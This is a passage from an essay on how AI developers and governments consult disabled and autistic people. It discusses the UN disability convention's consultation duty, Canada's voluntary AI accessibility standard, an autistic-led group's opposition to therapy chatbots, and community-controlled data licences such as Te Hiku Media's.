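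The autistic people in the study were Twitter users who tweeted about autism and mentioned being autistic in their profiles. The researchers cite an estimate that about a third of autistic adults diagnosed in childhood have severe difficulties with communication, and few of those adults are likely to be on Twitter. Even a perfect match between a self-advocacy group and autistic Twitter users would not show that the group speaks for these adults. There may be many of them, since nearly 40% of US children with autism whose cognitive ability was on record had an intellectual disability, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Raises Autism Prevalence Estimate* (2025).

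Some ethicists have urged self-advocacy groups to seek the endorsement of parents and carers who know severely disabled autistic people well. Others reply that parents can't reliably represent their children, or that parents deserve to be heard on their own behalf. A developer can take account of all three positions by recording whether a parent is describing the child's reactions or the parent's own needs.

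### The legal duty to consult

International law settles part of this argument for governments. Article 4(3) of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities obliges countries that have ratified it to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, including children. The duty covers laws and policies that carry out the convention and other decisions on issues relating to disabled people. Governments must consult through disabled people's representative organisations, so a survey alone is not enough.

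In General Comment No. 7 (2018), the UN committee that monitors the convention says that an organisation counts only if disabled people lead and govern it and make up a clear majority of its members. A charity that works for disabled people but is run by others doesn't qualify. The committee does allow for family organisations that support children or people with intellectual disabilities who want their relatives' help. On this reading, a government that consulted only a parent-led autism charity would probably fail in its duty, but ignoring families altogether could leave out the people who depend on them most.

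The article binds states, so a ministry that drafts rules for AI in schools has to consult disabled people's organisations, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no such duty when they revise their models' rules. The United States, where both companies are based, has signed the convention but never ratified it.

In December 2025, Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, published a standard that turns the same idea into instructions for organisations that build, buy or use AI. An organisation that follows the standard must seek disabled people's input at every stage, from planning to monitoring, and include them in governance. Before it uses a system that affects disabled people, it must pay disabled people or disability organisations fairly to test whether the system is accessible. It must agree with national disability organisations on what level of risk is unacceptable, and keep a public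 register of harms and contested decisions. It must also let people ask for a human decision instead of an automated one.

The standard is especially useful on a problem it calls "statistical discrimination". Systems that learn from averages tend to be wrong about people who are far from average. According to the standard, representing disabled people in proportion to their numbers doesn't fix this, because a group accurately represented at 2% of the data is still a small minority of it. The standard therefore says that a risk assessment must not rest solely on what happens to the majority, and that risks to disabled people take priority.

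The standard is voluntary. It uses "shall" throughout, but defines the word as what a user must do to comply with the standard. Accessibility Standards Canada has no power to enforce it, and *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Baker Botts, describes it as not legally enforceable by any Canadian authority. A law could make the standard mandatory later, and a public body could already write it into a contract with a supplier.

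Even an organisation that followed every clause would be largely free to choose whom to ask. Several clauses call for feedback from "people with disabilities or disability organizations", so a company could consult whichever was more likely to agree with it. The standard also has no guidance on what to do when disabled people want opposite things.

### Organisations that say no

Autistics for Autistics (A4A), a Canadian self-advocacy organisation, opposes the use of AI chatbots in autism therapy. A4A Ontario's *Canada's Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (22 November 2026) describes therapy in which a chatbot in a soft toy plays with a child as young as three, or teaches her to smile, while the therapist watches on monitors from another room. The board argues that this saves therapy centres money and deprives children of the human contact they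 most need. It also objects to AI toys, friendships and relationships, because "People need people". The organisation says it is the first autistic-led group to take this position publicly.

Other neurodivergent people want AI tools and worry about losing them. Olusunle writes in *How neurodivergent minds could humanize AI governance* that many neurodivergent people rely on AI and other digital tools to organise their thoughts, manage time and communicate clearly. Schools and employers that ban such tools may forget that some people find them essential. The article is an opinion piece by a university marketing officer and gives no figures for how many people feel this way. But several autistic adults in the interviews about disclosure also liked getting specific, step-by-step replies from a chatbot.

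The two positions conflict less than they appear to. A4A mainly objects to therapy for small children, who didn't choose it, while Olusunle has in mind adults and students who picked a tool for their own purposes. A developer could refuse to sell talking toys to therapy centres and still help an office worker write a difficult email. The main disagreement is about companionship. In its statement, A4A advises people to "touch grass" and offers no support to an autistic adult who enjoys talking to a chatbot in the evening.

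A4A's reasons conflict with the expectation that autistic people will ask for more solitude. A developer who consults an autistic-led organisation about weakening a rule that encourages company might be told to strengthen it. OpenAI's "Respect real-world ties" is closer to A4A's view than to that of the autistic interviewee who welcomed advice to stay home. A4A's statement comes from its board and reports no survey of its members, so it doesn't show which view is more common.

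It does show that some people reject the choice a consultation offers them. A rater comparing four chatbot replies can't answer that no chatbot should be in the room. Tang and colleagues quote the autistic scholar J. Logan Smilges making a similar point about technology meant to include disabled people: "if anything, I wanted less access." A company can allow for this in a consultation by asking whether it should build a product at all before asking how the product should behave. If the company has already decided, it should tell participants so. Otherwise, their help in choosing the toy's voice may later be taken as consent to the toy.

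### Communities that control their own data

An organisation that owns data a developer wants can set conditions on its use as well as comment. For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three disability organisations representing people with dwarfism or vision impairments. Each had assembled 400 photographs for training and testing image generators, showing its members as they wished to be seen. The researchers ran a class on copyright, then helped each organisation write its own licence based on a standard Creative Commons one.

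The three licences differed in ways that a general rule about respectful representation would not have covered. A Kenyan organisation that works with visually impaired people, many of them children, had seen pictures of disabled people turned into jokes online, so it allowed copying but no alteration. The second organisation welcomed most uses, including AI development, if they supported values such as reducing stigma. The third, which represents people with dwarfism, banned all pharmaceutical use because its members had long resisted appearing in advertisements for treatments. It also banned entertainment such as wrestling and circus acts. An outsider who wanted to protect people with dwarfism might have thought to ban circus acts but would probably have allowed medical research.

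All three organisations doubted that they could enforce their terms. One asked whether the conditions were "just suggestions in the hope" that people would respect them, and who would check. Choksi and colleagues accept that a licence can't prevent misuse, and they call for websites that host data to log access and take down misused material. The licences may also be legally weak, because the Creative Commons licence that all three started from allows commercial use and alteration. If an added clause forbids either of these, a company could argue about which terms apply.

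Community control doesn't settle who speaks for the community. One project leader in each organisation made the final decisions about its data, and only two of the three leaders had the disability in question. The organisation for people with dwarfism had found it hard to speak for everyone. When it expressed support for Black Lives Matter, some members objected so strongly that it put several on probation, and some were only beginning to return five years later. Its leader also said that members from long-established families have more influence, and that places on an important committee depend on personal connections. A developer who negotiates with such an organisation hears from its influential members first, just as a government does when it consults a charity.

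The organisations' bargaining power was also limited because they received funding for the project, and the agreement called for them to release their photographs publicly. They could decide the terms for sharing the photographs, but the plan did not include the option of keeping them private.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, kept more control. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading phrases, and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software and turned down outside companies that wanted the data. Its licence is based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings on the community's behalf and permits uses that benefit Māori. Because it holds the data and has its own engineers, it can refuse outside companies and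 still have speech recognition in te reo Māori.

An autistic organisation could do something similar with preference data. Its members could rate a few thousand replies about work, friendship and noise, explain their choices, and let developers train on the results only under agreed conditions, such as publishing how well the finished model predicts members' ratings. The organisation would have bargaining power as long as developers couldn't get equally good data elsewhere, but Te Hiku's experience suggests they often can. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognition system it released in 2022, on internet recordings that included te reo Māori, and Te Hiku objected that nobody had asked the people whose language it was.
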